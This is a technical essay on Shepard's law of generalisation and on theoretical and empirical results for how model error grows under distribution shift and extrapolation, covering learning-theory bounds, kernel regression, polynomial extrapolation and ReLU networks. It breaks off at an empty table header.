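Experiments are more convincing when they set the distance scale independently of the responses. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports one such experiment, in which bees learned to find sugar water at one location. Their responses to containers elsewhere followed Shepard's law for both distance and direction from a landmark, on scales derived from theory.

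So the law isn't circular, but it is less useful for prediction than it appears. To predict a person's response to a new stimulus, a researcher must first locate that stimulus on the map, which usually requires more judgements from people.

### Exceptions and later evidence

The best-known exception to the exponential law concerns stimuli that are hard to tell apart. In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Nosofsky found that a Gaussian curve, exp(−d²/2σ²), described people's confusions between such stimuli better than an exponential. Shepard's explanation is that internal noise can turn an exponential into a Gaussian when training includes several similar stimuli and the test comes after a delay, as summarised in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022).

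The difference matters close to the training example, where a Gaussian is almost flat. With σ = 2, the failure rates at distances 1 to 4 are 12, 39, 68 and 86%, so the rate accelerates at first and then levels off. At short distances it grows roughly with the square of distance, which an experimenter who tested only that range might mistake for exponential growth.

One explanation for when each curve should appear is efficient coding, the idea that a perceptual system uses its limited capacity to avoid the worst confusions. Chris Sims linked this idea to Shepard's law in 2018, using stimuli that included synthesised instrument sounds and patterns of vibration. In the standard mathematics, an optimal system mistakes A for B with probability proportional to exp(−λ × loss), where the loss measures how bad the mistake is, apart from factors that cancel out in Shepard's g. The curve is exponential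 if the loss grows in proportion to distance and Gaussian if it grows with the square of distance.

Others have questioned whether one curve fits every domain. Aldridge (1995), in *Generalization in the vowel space*, argued that the law conflicts with the perceptual magnet effect, in which listeners find it harder to distinguish a vowel from its neighbours when the vowel is typical. The objection is strongest if distance is measured physically, because psychological distance could be shorter around typical vowels. *Is Generalization General?* reports differences between learning to predict an outcome and learning categories. *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, however, finds that when people invent their own names for new objects, the chance that two objects get the same name falls exponentially with their dissimilarity.

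Marjieh and colleagues ran the largest test, with 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They used 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were, and collected 390,819 new judgements from 2,406 people in the United States, who were asked how likely one animal, fruit or vegetable was to have an invented enzyme that another had. For each set of judgements, they built a four-dimensional map and compared how well an exponential, a straight line and a quadratic fit. The table gives R², the share of variation each curve accounts for.

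| Judgement and pictures | Exponential | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, animals | 0.854 | 0.784 | 0.854 |
| Similarity, fruits | 0.575 | 0.441 | 0.563 |
| Similarity, vegetables | 0.645 | 0.509 | 0.633 |
| Enzyme, animals | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.521 |
| Enzyme, fruits | 0.320 | 0.301 | 0.316 |
| Enzyme, vegetables | 0.202 | 0.184 | 0.192 |

Marjieh and colleagues regard this as direct evidence for the law. It is good evidence that the curve is steepest at the start, since every fitted quadratic also had that shape, but weaker evidence that it is exponential. On the enzyme question, the one that measures generalisation, the exponential beat a straight line by only about two percentage points. Their exponential also had an adjustable floor. For the enzyme question about vegetables, the fitted curve levelled off at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would bend on a logarithmic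 axis, where a pure exponential would be straight.

Similarity judgements also predicted generalisation judgements imperfectly, with correlations of 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. So even in people, a semantic distance based on similarity ratings may miss much of what determines whether they extend a property to something new.

### Tests in neural networks

Shepard and Kannappan built a small network with 20 inputs, one for each stimulus along a single dimension such as pitch. Its hidden units represented intervals of different lengths, and Shepard and Kannappan made the connections to those units exponentially weaker for longer intervals. After training on one stimulus, the network's response fell exponentially on either side of it. More training raised the whole curve without changing its shape. A network can therefore implement Shepard's theory, but the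 exponential came from the connection strengths they chose. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* likewise obtains an approximate exponential from a network whose representation of stimuli matches a special case of the theory.

Shepard and Kannappan then trained the network on all 20 stimuli, of which five neighbouring ones had the consequence. Its response approached 1 for those five and 0 for the other fifteen. This fits the theory, which predicts that a learner's curve moves towards the true pattern of consequences as the learner gains information. The exponential describes a learner that has seen very little, so it is a doubtful model for a network with a large training set.

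Rustom and colleagues tested the law in AlexNet, an image classifier whose internal representations were not designed to follow Shepard's theory. They trained versions of it on 15 classes of animals, using 3,019 photographs of animals, many of them camouflaged. AlexNet's last layer before its output has one unit per class, and the class with the highest activation is the network's prediction. The researchers used these 15 activations to map the test images in three dimensions, then plotted each image's activation for its correct class against its distance from the centre of that class.

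When distance was measured from the average position, the points split into two branches, with activation falling with distance in one and rising in the other. Rustom and colleagues therefore searched for a centre from which activation would fall steadily. The decline from that centre was close to a straight line, whereas people and animals typically show an exponential or Gaussian curve. Camouflaged images fell on the same line as clear ones, mostly near the bottom, even for a network trained only on clear images. That network classified 83% of clear test images correctly and 52% of camouflaged ones.

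The straight line is weak evidence about the shape of generalisation, because the search for a centre guaranteed some of the steady decline. The activation on the vertical axis was also one of the 15 numbers used to calculate distance, so the geometry of the map alone could produce a roughly linear relation.

Even if the line is real, errors need not grow linearly. AlexNet converts activations into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Suppose the correct class's activation starts 5 units above that of a single rival, and the gap shrinks by 1 unit with each unit of distance. The probability the network gives to the wrong class is then 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50% at distances 0 to 5. These values follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential for the first few steps. Rustom and colleagues didn't plot errors against distance, so their experiment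 doesn't show whether AlexNet's errors follow this curve.

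## What learning theory permits as the test distribution moves away

Given a model's error on its training distribution, learning theorists try to bound how high its error can be on a test distribution some distance away. Measurements of one network on one set of images can't show how bad errors could become elsewhere. The bounds depend heavily on what the theorists assume, and one of them contains an exponential.

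### Why a guarantee needs assumptions

Suppose two possible rules for a yes-or-no task, f and g, agree on the support of the training distribution (the inputs that can occur in training) and give opposite answers everywhere else. The training data look the same under both rules, so a learner produces the same model whichever rule is correct. If that model errs on 10% of test inputs outside the support when f is correct, it errs on 90% of them when g is correct. More data from the same distribution can't help, and neither can staying close to the support, because f and g differ immediately outside it.

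Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The intended rule fits the data perfectly, but so does a rule that swaps the two answers whenever that pixel is yellow, and a network can represent both about equally easily. Changing one pixel could therefore raise the error from 0% to 100%. No one expects real networks to behave like this, but only an assumption about which rules networks tend to learn can rule it out.

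Even with only three candidate rules, a learner may be unable to identify the correct one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* for any three yes-or-no rules over infinitely many inputs. At least two of the three must agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. An adversary can fill a training set of any size with those inputs, and the learner then can't tell which of the two rules is correct. The theorem is about exact identification and doesn't imply a high error rate, because the two rules might differ on only one input.

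The right assumption about the correct function can also make distance irrelevant. If the function is known to be a straight line and the data contain no noise, two points determine it everywhere, and the error is zero at any distance. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) gives a general version of this result. If a function's values on the support of the training distribution determine the whole function, generalisation can be possible even when the test distribution is arbitrarily far away.

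Linearity helps less with classification, because many straight boundaries can separate the same two clusters of training points. Tilting a boundary by one degree barely changes it near the data but moves it 1.7 units at a distance of 100 units. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that even linear classification is not guaranteed to generalise unless the relevant features have overlapping support in training and testing.

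Covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same, is also too weak an assumption to guarantee low test error. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that there is still no guarantee if only one of two further assumptions holds: that the training and test inputs have similar distributions, or that some available classifier has low error on both.

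### Additive bounds

The simplest guarantee uses total variation. Let P be the training distribution, Q the test distribution, and A the model's failure region, which is the set of inputs it gets wrong. Under covariate shift, A stays the same when the distribution changes. The probability of A can differ between P and Q by at most their total variation, so

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q)

where P(A) is the error on the training distribution and Q(A) is the error on the test distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a looser version with twice the total variation and a further term for changes in the correct labels.

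Total variation covers every possible failure region, including ones that no available classifier could have. It is also impossible to estimate accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions. Ben-David and colleagues' main bound therefore considers only a chosen set of classifiers, H:

error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Here ½ d(P, Q) is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on P and how often they disagree on Q. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on P and Q that any single classifier in H achieves.

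The proof compares the trained classifier h with h*, the classifier whose errors on the training and test distributions add up to λ. On the test distribution, h can err only where h* errs or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on test inputs than on training inputs, where they can disagree only if at least one of them errs. The error of h on the test distribution is therefore at most its error on the training distribution plus ½ d plus λ. Researchers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs if H isn't too complex, but λ depends on the correct test labels, so in practice they have to assume that it is small.

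Even a bound based on this distance can greatly overestimate the test error. In the red-pixel example, the intended rule and the rule that swaps answers agree on every training image but disagree on every test image with a yellow pixel. The distance term is then 100%, although the change in color would not affect a network that ignores the pixel. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both the correct rule and the learned rule depend on only a few input features. If those features have the same distribution in training and testing, the test error stays low with enough training data, however much the other features change.

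For numerical predictions, the usual additive bound combines Wasserstein distance with a limit on how steep the functions are. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output changes by at most L for each unit its input moves. If the correct function f has constant L₁ and the model has constant L₂, their difference changes by at most L₁ + L₂ per unit. Between training and testing, the inputs move by the Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) on average, so

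average error on Q ≤ average error on P + (L₁ + L₂) · W(P, Q)

All three bounds are linear in their own distance, but they are only upper limits, so error can follow any curve below the line, including an exponential. For example, an error that grows exponentially from 0.1% to 100% as total variation goes from 0 to 1 stays below the first bound. The Lipschitz bound is more restrictive because Wasserstein distance has no maximum, and exponential growth eventually exceeds any straight line. Sustained exponential growth in absolute error would therefore require the correct function or the model to become ever steeper.

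### Why additive bounds fail in high dimensions

These bounds become almost useless when the inputs have many variables. *Into the danger zone* considers training inputs spread evenly through a d-dimensional unit cube, and test inputs spread through a cube whose sides are longer by δ. The Wasserstein distance between the two is then roughly δ√d, because small changes in each variable add up.

Stretching the small cube into the large one moves a typical point by about δ√(d/3). For greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, d is 10,000, so lengthening the sides by 10% moves a typical point by about 5.8. If the correct function and the model both have Lipschitz constant 1, the bound adds about 11.5 to the average error. Yet the standard deviation of such a function over the training cube is at most 0.32 in any number of dimensions. The bound therefore allows an error more than thirty times the function's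 standard deviation.

Total variation is no better as a measure of distance. Suppose the training data are uniform over a cube in 100 variables, and the test data are uniform over a cube with sides 10% longer. About 99.99% of the test data then fall outside the training cube, so total variation is close to its maximum even though each variable's range has grown by only 10%.

The distance term also doesn't shrink as the model improves on its training distribution. *Into the danger zone* reports two experiments, on the weight of an aircraft wing and on fluid flow, in which the networks' test errors kept falling with more training data even though the Wasserstein distances were large.

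### Multiplicative bounds

Another kind of bound multiplies the training error instead of adding to it. Let w(x) = q(x)/p(x) be the ratio of the test density to the training density. If w is never more than 20, the test error is at most 20 times the training error. But w often has no upper bound. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, point out that this happens even when p and q are bell curves with the same width and different means.

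The average of w² may still be finite. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

Q(A) = ∫_A w(x) p(x) dx ≤ √(P(A) · ∫ w(x)² p(x) dx) = √(P(A) · exp(D₂))

where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2 of the test distribution from the training distribution. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a general version for every order α above 1:

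Q(A) ≤ (P(A) · exp(D_α))^((α−1)/α)

The exponential in the theory comes from how the divergence is defined. D₂ is the logarithm of the average squared density ratio, w², so exp(D₂) is that average. If we measured distance by the average instead of its logarithm, the same inequality would give a square-root law.

### A worked example with two bell curves

Suppose the training inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the test inputs follow N(μ,1). Suppose also that the model fails on a region that contains 0.1% of the training distribution. Then D₂ = μ², so the order-2 bound is √(0.001 · exp(μ²)).

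In this example, we can calculate the true worst case. The density ratio, exp(μx − μ²/2), increases with x, so the test error is highest when the failures are on the largest inputs, those above 3.09. The test error is then Φ(μ − 3.09), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from N(0,1) is below z.

| Shift μ | Additive bound (total variation) | Multiplicative bound, order 2 | Multiplicative bound, best order | True worst case |
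|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 38% | 5.2% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 68% | 23% | 23% | 14% |
| 3 | 87% | Above 100% | 77% | 46% |

As μ increases, the order-2 bound grows faster than exponentially, while the relative growth of the true worst case slows. From one row to the next, the bound is multiplied by about 1.6, then 4.5, then 12. The true worst case is multiplied by about 18, then 7.5, then 3.4, and a further unit of μ would multiply it by only 1.8. The bound is therefore misleading as a prediction of how the worst-case error grows.

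Much of this difference comes from fixing the order at 2. For these bell curves, D_α = αμ²/2, and the best order for each shift μ is about 3.7/μ. With that order, the bound becomes exp(−(3.72 − μ)²/2) for shifts up to 3.72. This bound also flattens on a logarithmic axis, and it is much closer to the true worst case at μ = 3.

On the probit scale, which converts each error rate into the z for which Φ(z) equals that rate, the worst case is a straight line that rises by one for each unit of μ, whatever the initial error. The proportional growth does depend on the initial error. If the initial error is 10%, the worst case rises to 39, 76 and 96% after one, two and three units. The first unit therefore multiplies the error by about 4, compared with about 18 when the initial error is 0.1%, so no single exponential rate could describe both models.

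### When the worst case actually happens

A linear classifier can follow the worst-case curve exactly. Suppose the inputs of one class form a Gaussian cloud whose centre is 3.09 standard deviations from the classifier's boundary. If the cloud moves μ standard deviations straight towards the boundary while the correct labels stay the same, the error is Φ(μ − 3.09).

Moving the cloud in any other direction produces less error. Only the part of the shift that points towards the boundary matters, so a shift at an angle θ to that direction gives an error of Φ(μ cos θ − 3.09). Moving parallel to the boundary changes nothing, and moving away reduces the error. In 100 dimensions, a shift in a random direction typically moves the cloud towards or away from the boundary by only about a tenth of the shift's length. A shift of 3 would then change the error from 0.1% to about 0.26% if it moves towards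 the boundary or 0.035% if it moves away, compared with 46% in the worst case. The size of a shift therefore doesn't determine the error on its own, though real shifts aren't random and some may point straight at a boundary.

Mansour and colleagues show that their bound is nearly the best possible if D₂ is the only thing known about the shift. For any model that makes some errors, they construct a test distribution that makes the inputs it gets wrong more probable and all other inputs less probable. With a training error of 0.1% and D₂ = 1, they can make those inputs 41 times as probable, which raises the error to 4.1%. The bound is 5.2%, and a bell curve at the same divergence reaches at most 1.8%. A test distribution comes this close to the bound only if it adds probability to exactly the inputs that the model gets wrong.

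### How much training data a shift requires

The amount of training data needed to keep the test error low can grow faster than exponentially with the shift, even though the worst-case error flattens. Aaronson and colleagues show how many training examples are enough to reach a chosen test error when some available rule is exactly correct. The number depends on how small a region's training probability can be when its test probability is at least the chosen error.

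For a test error of 5% in the bell-curve example, the such region that is rarest in training is the top 5% of test inputs. At μ = 3, these are inputs above about 4.64, which occur fewer than twice in a million training draws. Ignoring logarithmic factors, shifts of 1, 2 and 3 multiply the number of examples that is enough by about 12, 370 and 29,000. This number is another upper bound, so a learner with a helpful preference for simple rules may need far fewer.

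A common remedy is importance weighting, which weights each training example by w(x) so that the training data resemble the test data. The variance of these weights is exp(D₂) − 1, or about 8,100 at μ = 3, so a few examples can dominate the result.

Cortes and colleagues tested this method on a two-dimensional task in which the training and test distributions were each a mixture of two bell curves. When the training curves were 0.3 times as wide as the test curves, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples. When they were 0.75 times as wide, learning succeeded fairly quickly. A likely explanation from their theory is that, for bell curves, the variance of the weights is finite only if the training curve is more than 0.71 times as wide as the test curve.

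### An exact formula for average error

Upper bounds have to cover the worst case, but for some models theorists can calculate the average error. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, by Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, does this for kernel regression, which predicts a number for a new input from that input's similarity to the training examples. Extremely wide neural networks can behave like kernel regression, so the result is relevant to them too.

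The kernel, which is the formula for similarity, breaks the correct function into components φ₁, φ₂ and so on. The model learns some of these from fewer examples than others. Without noise in the training labels, the average squared error on the test distribution is

E_Q = E_P + vᵀO′v

where E_P is the error when testing on the training distribution. The vector v contains the part of each component that the model hasn't yet learned:

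vᵢ = κaᵢ / (Nηᵢ + κ)

Here aᵢ is the amount of component i in the correct function, ηᵢ measures how readily the kernel learns that component, and N is the number of training examples. The constant κ depends on the kernel, N and how strongly training penalises complicated functions.

The matrix O′ describes the shift. It equals the matrix of overlaps Oᵢⱼ = ∫ q(x) φᵢ(x) φⱼ(x) dx, which measure the size of the components on test inputs, minus a multiple of the identity matrix. If the two distributions are the same, O′ is zero. Otherwise it can have positive and negative eigenvalues, so vᵀO′v can be positive or negative. The error rises if the unlearned parts of the function are larger on the test inputs and can fall if they are smaller. The formula contains no general distance between P and Q.

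In a simple case, the true function is a straight line through the origin and the model has learned a slightly wrong slope. Its squared error is then proportional to x², which averages 1 + μ² over N(μ,1). Moving the test mean μ from 0 to 1, 2 or 3 therefore multiplies the average squared error by 2, 5 or 10, so the error grows quadratically rather than exponentially.

Canatar and colleagues checked the formula on 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines. They kept the training distribution uniform and adjusted the probability of each image in the test distribution, once to minimise the predicted error and once to maximise it. The error of trained networks with 2,000 units per layer fell under the first shift and rose under the second, closely matching the predictions. This agreement is important evidence for the formula because its derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics,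 which isn't mathematically rigorous. However, every test image could also appear in training, so the experiment doesn't show how the networks would handle new kinds of image.

They also fixed a uniform test distribution and searched for the best distribution for drawing 30 training examples. The best one favoured typical-looking digits and gave a lower error than training on the test distribution itself, although the advantage could disappear with larger training sets. Error therefore need not be lowest at distance zero, although a law of exponential growth would require it to be.

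## How polynomials and neural networks continue a function beyond its data

Outside the range of the training data, a model's error depends on how the model continues the function. Polynomials tend to shoot off towards infinity, like the curve in Howard's comparison, whereas many neural networks continue in a straight line or level off at a constant value.

### Polynomials

Suppose we fit a polynomial of degree n to data on the interval from −1 to 1, and the fit is slightly wrong. At a point ω beyond the interval, the mistake can be much larger. According to *Into the danger zone*, it can exceed its typical (root-mean-square) size inside the interval by a factor of at most

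n · ζ(ω)^n, where ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1)

Chebyshev polynomials show that errors can grow this steeply. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree n stays between −1 and 1 inside the interval, but outside it soon comes very close to half of ζ(ω)^n.

| ω | ζ(ω) | ζ(ω)^10 | Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.56 | 84 | 42 |
| 1.5 | 2.62 | 15,000 | 7,600 |
| 2 | 3.73 | 520,000 | 260,000 |
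| 3 | 5.83 | 45 million | 23 million |

If the fitted polynomial differs from the correct one by a thousandth of this Chebyshev polynomial, the difference is too small to see on a plot of the data, but it grows to 7.6 at ω = 1.5 and about 262 at ω = 2.

This growth is exponential in the degree but not in distance. At ω = 2, each extra degree multiplies the mistake by about 3.7. Just outside the interval, at ω = 1 + δ, ζ(ω)^n is roughly exp(n√(2δ)), which has the same square root as the Fourier bound. Far outside, ζ(ω) is close to 2ω, so the mistake grows as (2ω)^n, a power law. Exponential growth with distance would multiply the mistake by the same factor over each unit of distance, but the degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial grows by a factor of about 262,000 from ω = 1 to 2, 86 from 2 to 3, and 20 from 3 to 4.

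### How far smoothness allows extrapolation

A lower degree reduces this amplification but fits the function less closely. In *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, Demanet and Townsend (2016) find the best compromise for analytic functions, which are so smooth that a power series describes them near every point. Such a function extends to complex numbers near the interval. They assume that the extended function is analytic and its absolute value stays below a fixed bound inside an ellipse around the interval, with foci at −1 and 1. The ellipse's semi-axes add up to ρ, and a larger ρ means a smoother function.

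Suppose the function stays below 1 in the ellipse and every measurement on the interval is wrong by at most ε. A fitted polynomial of degree M then has two sources of error at a point x outside. The part of the function that the polynomial leaves out is about (ζ(x)/ρ)^M, which shrinks as M increases if ζ(x) is less than ρ. The amplified measurement error is about ε · ζ(x)^M, which grows with M. The two are equal when ρ^M = 1/ε, and with that degree the error is roughly

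ε^α(x), where α(x) = 1 − ln ζ(x) / ln ρ

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that becomes large near the edge of the ellipse. The exponent falls from 1 at the end of the data to 0 at x = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, where the ellipse crosses the real line. Beyond that point, the smoothness assumption does not limit the error.

Demanet and Townsend's example is the function 1/(1 + x²), for which ρ = 1 + √2 and the limit is x = √2, or about 1.41. They set ε to 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The formula gives errors of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at 1.1, 3 × 10⁻⁵ at 1.2, 0.006 at 1.3 and 0.6 at 1.4. The step from 1 to 1.1 multiplies the error by about 76 million, and the next three steps of 0.1 multiply it by about 1,500, 240 and 90. The error therefore grows extremely fast, but by a smaller factor at each step.

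The limit at √2 comes from the complex numbers i and −i, where 1/(1 + x²) is infinite, even though the curve does nothing unusual at √2 itself. Other functions that are equally smooth in this sense become infinite just past √2 on the real line, and a method that relies only on smoothness can't rule them out.

More measurements don't remove the problem. A polynomial fit to equally spaced measurements is stable only if its degree is at most about half the square root of the number of measurements. In this example, the best degree is about 40, which requires roughly 6,700 measurements. Beyond that, more measurements barely reduce the error if each may be wrong by ε in a direction that worsens the fit. If the measurement errors are independent and random, they partly cancel, so more measurements do reduce the error.

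Demanet and Townsend also prove that no other method, linear or nonlinear, can guarantee a substantially smaller error. They construct a function that stays below ε on the whole interval and still reaches about ε^α(x) outside it, so no method can distinguish it from zero using the data. The result applies to neural networks too, although a network may do much better on a particular function. *Analytic continuation in an annulus and in a Bernstein ellipse* (Grabovsky and Hovsepyan, 2018) derives the same exponent by solving directly for the worst-case function.

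### Losing digits in a disc and in a strip

Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, asks the same question for regions of other shapes. Suppose we know a function to within ε on one part of a region. Without a bound on its size elsewhere, its value outside that part could be anything, however small ε is. If we know that its size stays below ½ throughout the region, two candidates that fit the data can differ at a point z by at most ε^α(z), where the exponent α(z) depends on the shape of the region. If the data are correct to d digits, we can obtain α(z) · d digits at z.

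In a disc, digits disappear fairly slowly. If we know the function within radius 1 of the centre and it stays below ½ out to radius R, the largest possible difference at radius r is

ε · r^p, where p = ln(1/ε) / ln R

This is a power law in r. With data accurate to 16 digits and R = 10, the exponent is 16, so 8 accurate digits remain at r = √10.

The other region is a half-strip in the complex plane that extends infinitely far to the right and 1 unit above and below the real line. The data lie along its left end. At a distance x from the data along the centre line, the fraction of accurate digits that remain is approximately (4/π) · exp(−πx/2). The values in the table come from the exact formula, for data accurate to 16 digits.

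| Distance x | Digits that remain | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.66 |

Getting 3 correct digits at a distance of 2π would require starting with 45,000. Trefethen concludes that extrapolation along a strip is generally infeasible in practice. The traditional method, which moves from one small disc to the next with a new power series each time, loses even more accuracy, keeping only one of every 26 million digits over the same distance.

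Trefethen describes the loss of digits in the strip as exponential. The number of digits is a logarithm of the error, so the error itself grows more slowly than exponentially. The difference grows by a factor of about 670 billion over the first unit of distance, 2,000 over the second and 5 over the third, then levels off near 1, the largest difference that the assumed limit of ½ allows.

Hay and Sharon expect exponential growth when only a function's smoothness is known, which is close to the situation here. The theorems justify their pessimism about extrapolating far but not their expectation of exponential growth, because in the ellipse, the disc and the strip, each further unit of distance multiplies the worst-case error by a smaller factor than the previous unit did.

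### Functions of many variables

*Into the danger zone* (September 2026) identifies functions of many variables for which extrapolation is feasible. The training inputs are distributed uniformly over a cube in which every variable runs from −1 to 1. The test inputs can have any distribution inside a larger box, even one that places all of them outside the cube.

The main assumption concerns smoothness. The function must be holomorphic, which means analytic in complex variables, and it must be smoother in some variables than in others. A number bᵢ measures its roughness in variable i, and these numbers must shrink quickly enough for the sum of bᵢ^p to be finite, for some p between 0 and 1. A smaller p is a stronger assumption. If the box isn't too large and the training data contain no noise, the largest error anywhere in the box is, with high probability, at most

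C · (m / log⁴ m)^−(1/p − 1)

where m is the number of training examples. With p = ½, the error falls roughly as 1/m. The additive bounds can't give such a result, because their distance term doesn't shrink.

A polynomial in many variables is a sum of terms, and terms with high powers grow fastest outside the cube. To limit how much mistakes are amplified there, the proof uses only k terms whose combined amplification is at most √k, rather than every term up to some degree. Leaving out the others adds little error, because a function this smooth contains very little of them.

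With one variable, limiting the amplification like this makes the error inside the interval fall only as a power law in the number of terms, when it could have fallen exponentially. With very many variables, the error inside the cube falls only as a power law anyway, so less accuracy is lost. If the box extends equally far in every direction, the error falls with the same power inside and outside the cube. *Into the danger zone* calls this a "blessing of high dimensionality".

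The size of the box depends on s, a measure of how smooth the function is overall. If every variable runs from −ω to ω in testing, the theorem requires

ω < (r + 1/r)/2, where r = (1 + s)^(p/(2 − p))

For an error that falls as 1/m, the limit on ω is 1.03 when s = 1 and 1.34 when s = 10. With p close to 1, the error hardly falls as data are added, but the limits rise to nearly 1.25 and 5.5. The theorem also allows boxes that extend further and further in later variables, provided the function becomes smooth enough in them.

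The theorem describes how error falls with more data when the box stays the same. The constant C depends on the size of the box, but the theorem doesn't give a simple function for how C grows with distance. It is compatible with either exponential or much slower growth.

### Experiments with physical models

*Into the danger zone* tested how distance from the training data affects error, using a standard wing-weight formula with ten variables. The networks had 15 hidden layers of 150 units and trained on between 10 and 1,280 examples, with 30 runs for each number of examples. The test boxes extended a chosen fraction of the way to the largest box in which the formula is holomorphic. With the edge of the training data at 1, that largest box reaches 7 in the first variable but only 2.1 in the fifth. For every test box, the squared error fell as a power of the number of training examples, at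 a rate that depended on the size of the box.

The table lists the powers fitted in similar experiments on an electrical circuit and a piston. A power of 0.4 means that error falls as m^−0.4. The last column is calculated from the power.

| Function | Test range | Power | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Same as training | 0.40 | 6 times as much |
| Circuit | 1.3 times as wide | 0.19 | 38 times as much |
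| Piston | Same as training | 0.44 | 5 times as much |
| Piston | 1.4 times as wide | 0.21 | 27 times as much |

Because these powers differ, extra data widen the relative gap between in-distribution and OOD error. If the powers for the circuit hold from 10 to 1,280 examples, the in-distribution error falls by a factor of 7 and the OOD error by a factor of 2.5, so the ratio of OOD error to in-distribution error grows by a factor of 2.8. Any measured rate of error growth with distance may therefore be specific to the size of the training set.

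The fluid-flow experiment used a Fourier neural operator, a network that takes one function as input and outputs another, to predict how a two-dimensional flow develops from its initial state. The network trained on 150 to 4,800 smooth initial states and was tested on rougher ones. The squared error again fell as a power of the number of training examples, but more slowly for rougher states. In another experiment, the network predicted pressure in a porous material after training on materials whose permeability varied smoothly. On test materials with abrupt jumps in permeability, its error still fell with more training examples, but slowly.

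These results support the claim that networks can extrapolate some distance when the correct function is very smooth. They are less relevant to the theorem, which covers specially constructed networks that imitate polynomials and have freely adjustable weights only in the last layer. Building these networks requires knowing the size of the test box in advance. The experiments used ordinary networks built without that information.

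The theory is also too pessimistic for at least one function. In an experiment with polynomials in 32 variables, the theory predicted no convergence once ω reached 1.343, but the error kept falling with more data at ω = 1.6 and 1.8. *Into the danger zone* acknowledges that holomorphy is a strong assumption that many scientific problems don't satisfy. Image classification doesn't satisfy it either, at least if the correct answer jumps from one label to another.

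### ReLU networks continue in a straight line

A ReLU network has a finite number of the linear regions that Ji and colleagues studied, so a straight line away from the data eventually enters a last region and stays there. From that point on, the network's output changes exactly linearly with distance along the line.

The last region could in principle begin far from the data. But Keyulu Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent quickly approach a straight line in every direction from the origin. They also proved that these networks can extrapolate a linear function correctly if their training data cover enough directions. Their work covers real extrapolation rather than small shifts, but, as *Into the danger zone* points out, it doesn't bound the error for particular classes of function.

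The size of the error then depends on how far the correct function departs from a line. Suppose a network has learned a function perfectly between −3 and 3 and continues along the tangent at 3. For x², the tangent is 6x − 9, so the error is (x − 3)². The table compares four functions.

| Correct function | Error at x = 4 | Error at x = 6 | Error at x = 10 | Growth far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
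| sin x | 0.09 | 2.5 | 6.2 | Linear |
| x² | 1 | 9 | 49 | Quadratic |
| eˣ | 14 | 323 | 21,866 | Exponential |

A real network won't match the slope at the edge of the data exactly, which adds an error that grows linearly. Since a ReLU network continues along a line, its absolute error can keep growing exponentially only if the correct function does too. Early case numbers in an epidemic grow this way, and a network that continued them along a line would soon predict far too few cases.

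Even then, the result depends on how one measures error. For eˣ, the error is 26% of the correct value at x = 4, 80% at x = 6 and 99% at x = 10, so the absolute error grows exponentially while the relative error levels off near 100%.

The tanh units in the wing-weight experiment level off at −1 or 1 for large inputs, so a network made of them typically approaches a constant far from the data. If the target function were x², the error would still grow quadratically, because x² would keep growing while the network's output leveled off.

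Straight-line continuation can make a classifier extremely confident even far from its training data. If its scores for the different classes follow straight lines with different slopes, the gap between the top two keeps growing with distance, and the classifier's confidence approaches 100%. Matthias Hein and colleagues made this argument about ReLU networks in 2019.

However, moving ever further along a line in pixel space eventually makes an image brighter than any camera could record. Sketches, blurred photographs and pictures of unfamiliar objects all have pixel values within the normal range. Classifiers may never reach the straight-line region on such images, so their behaviour on these images has to be measured.

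### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks often become less confident as images and texts become more unusual. Their predictions drift towards the optimal constant solution, which is the best single answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input:

f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

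Here the yᵢ are the N correct answers in the training set and L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. For an ordinary classifier, f* is the frequency of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it gives each class a probability of 10%. For a network trained to minimise squared error, f* is the average of the training answers.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested each on one or more shifted versions:

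| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
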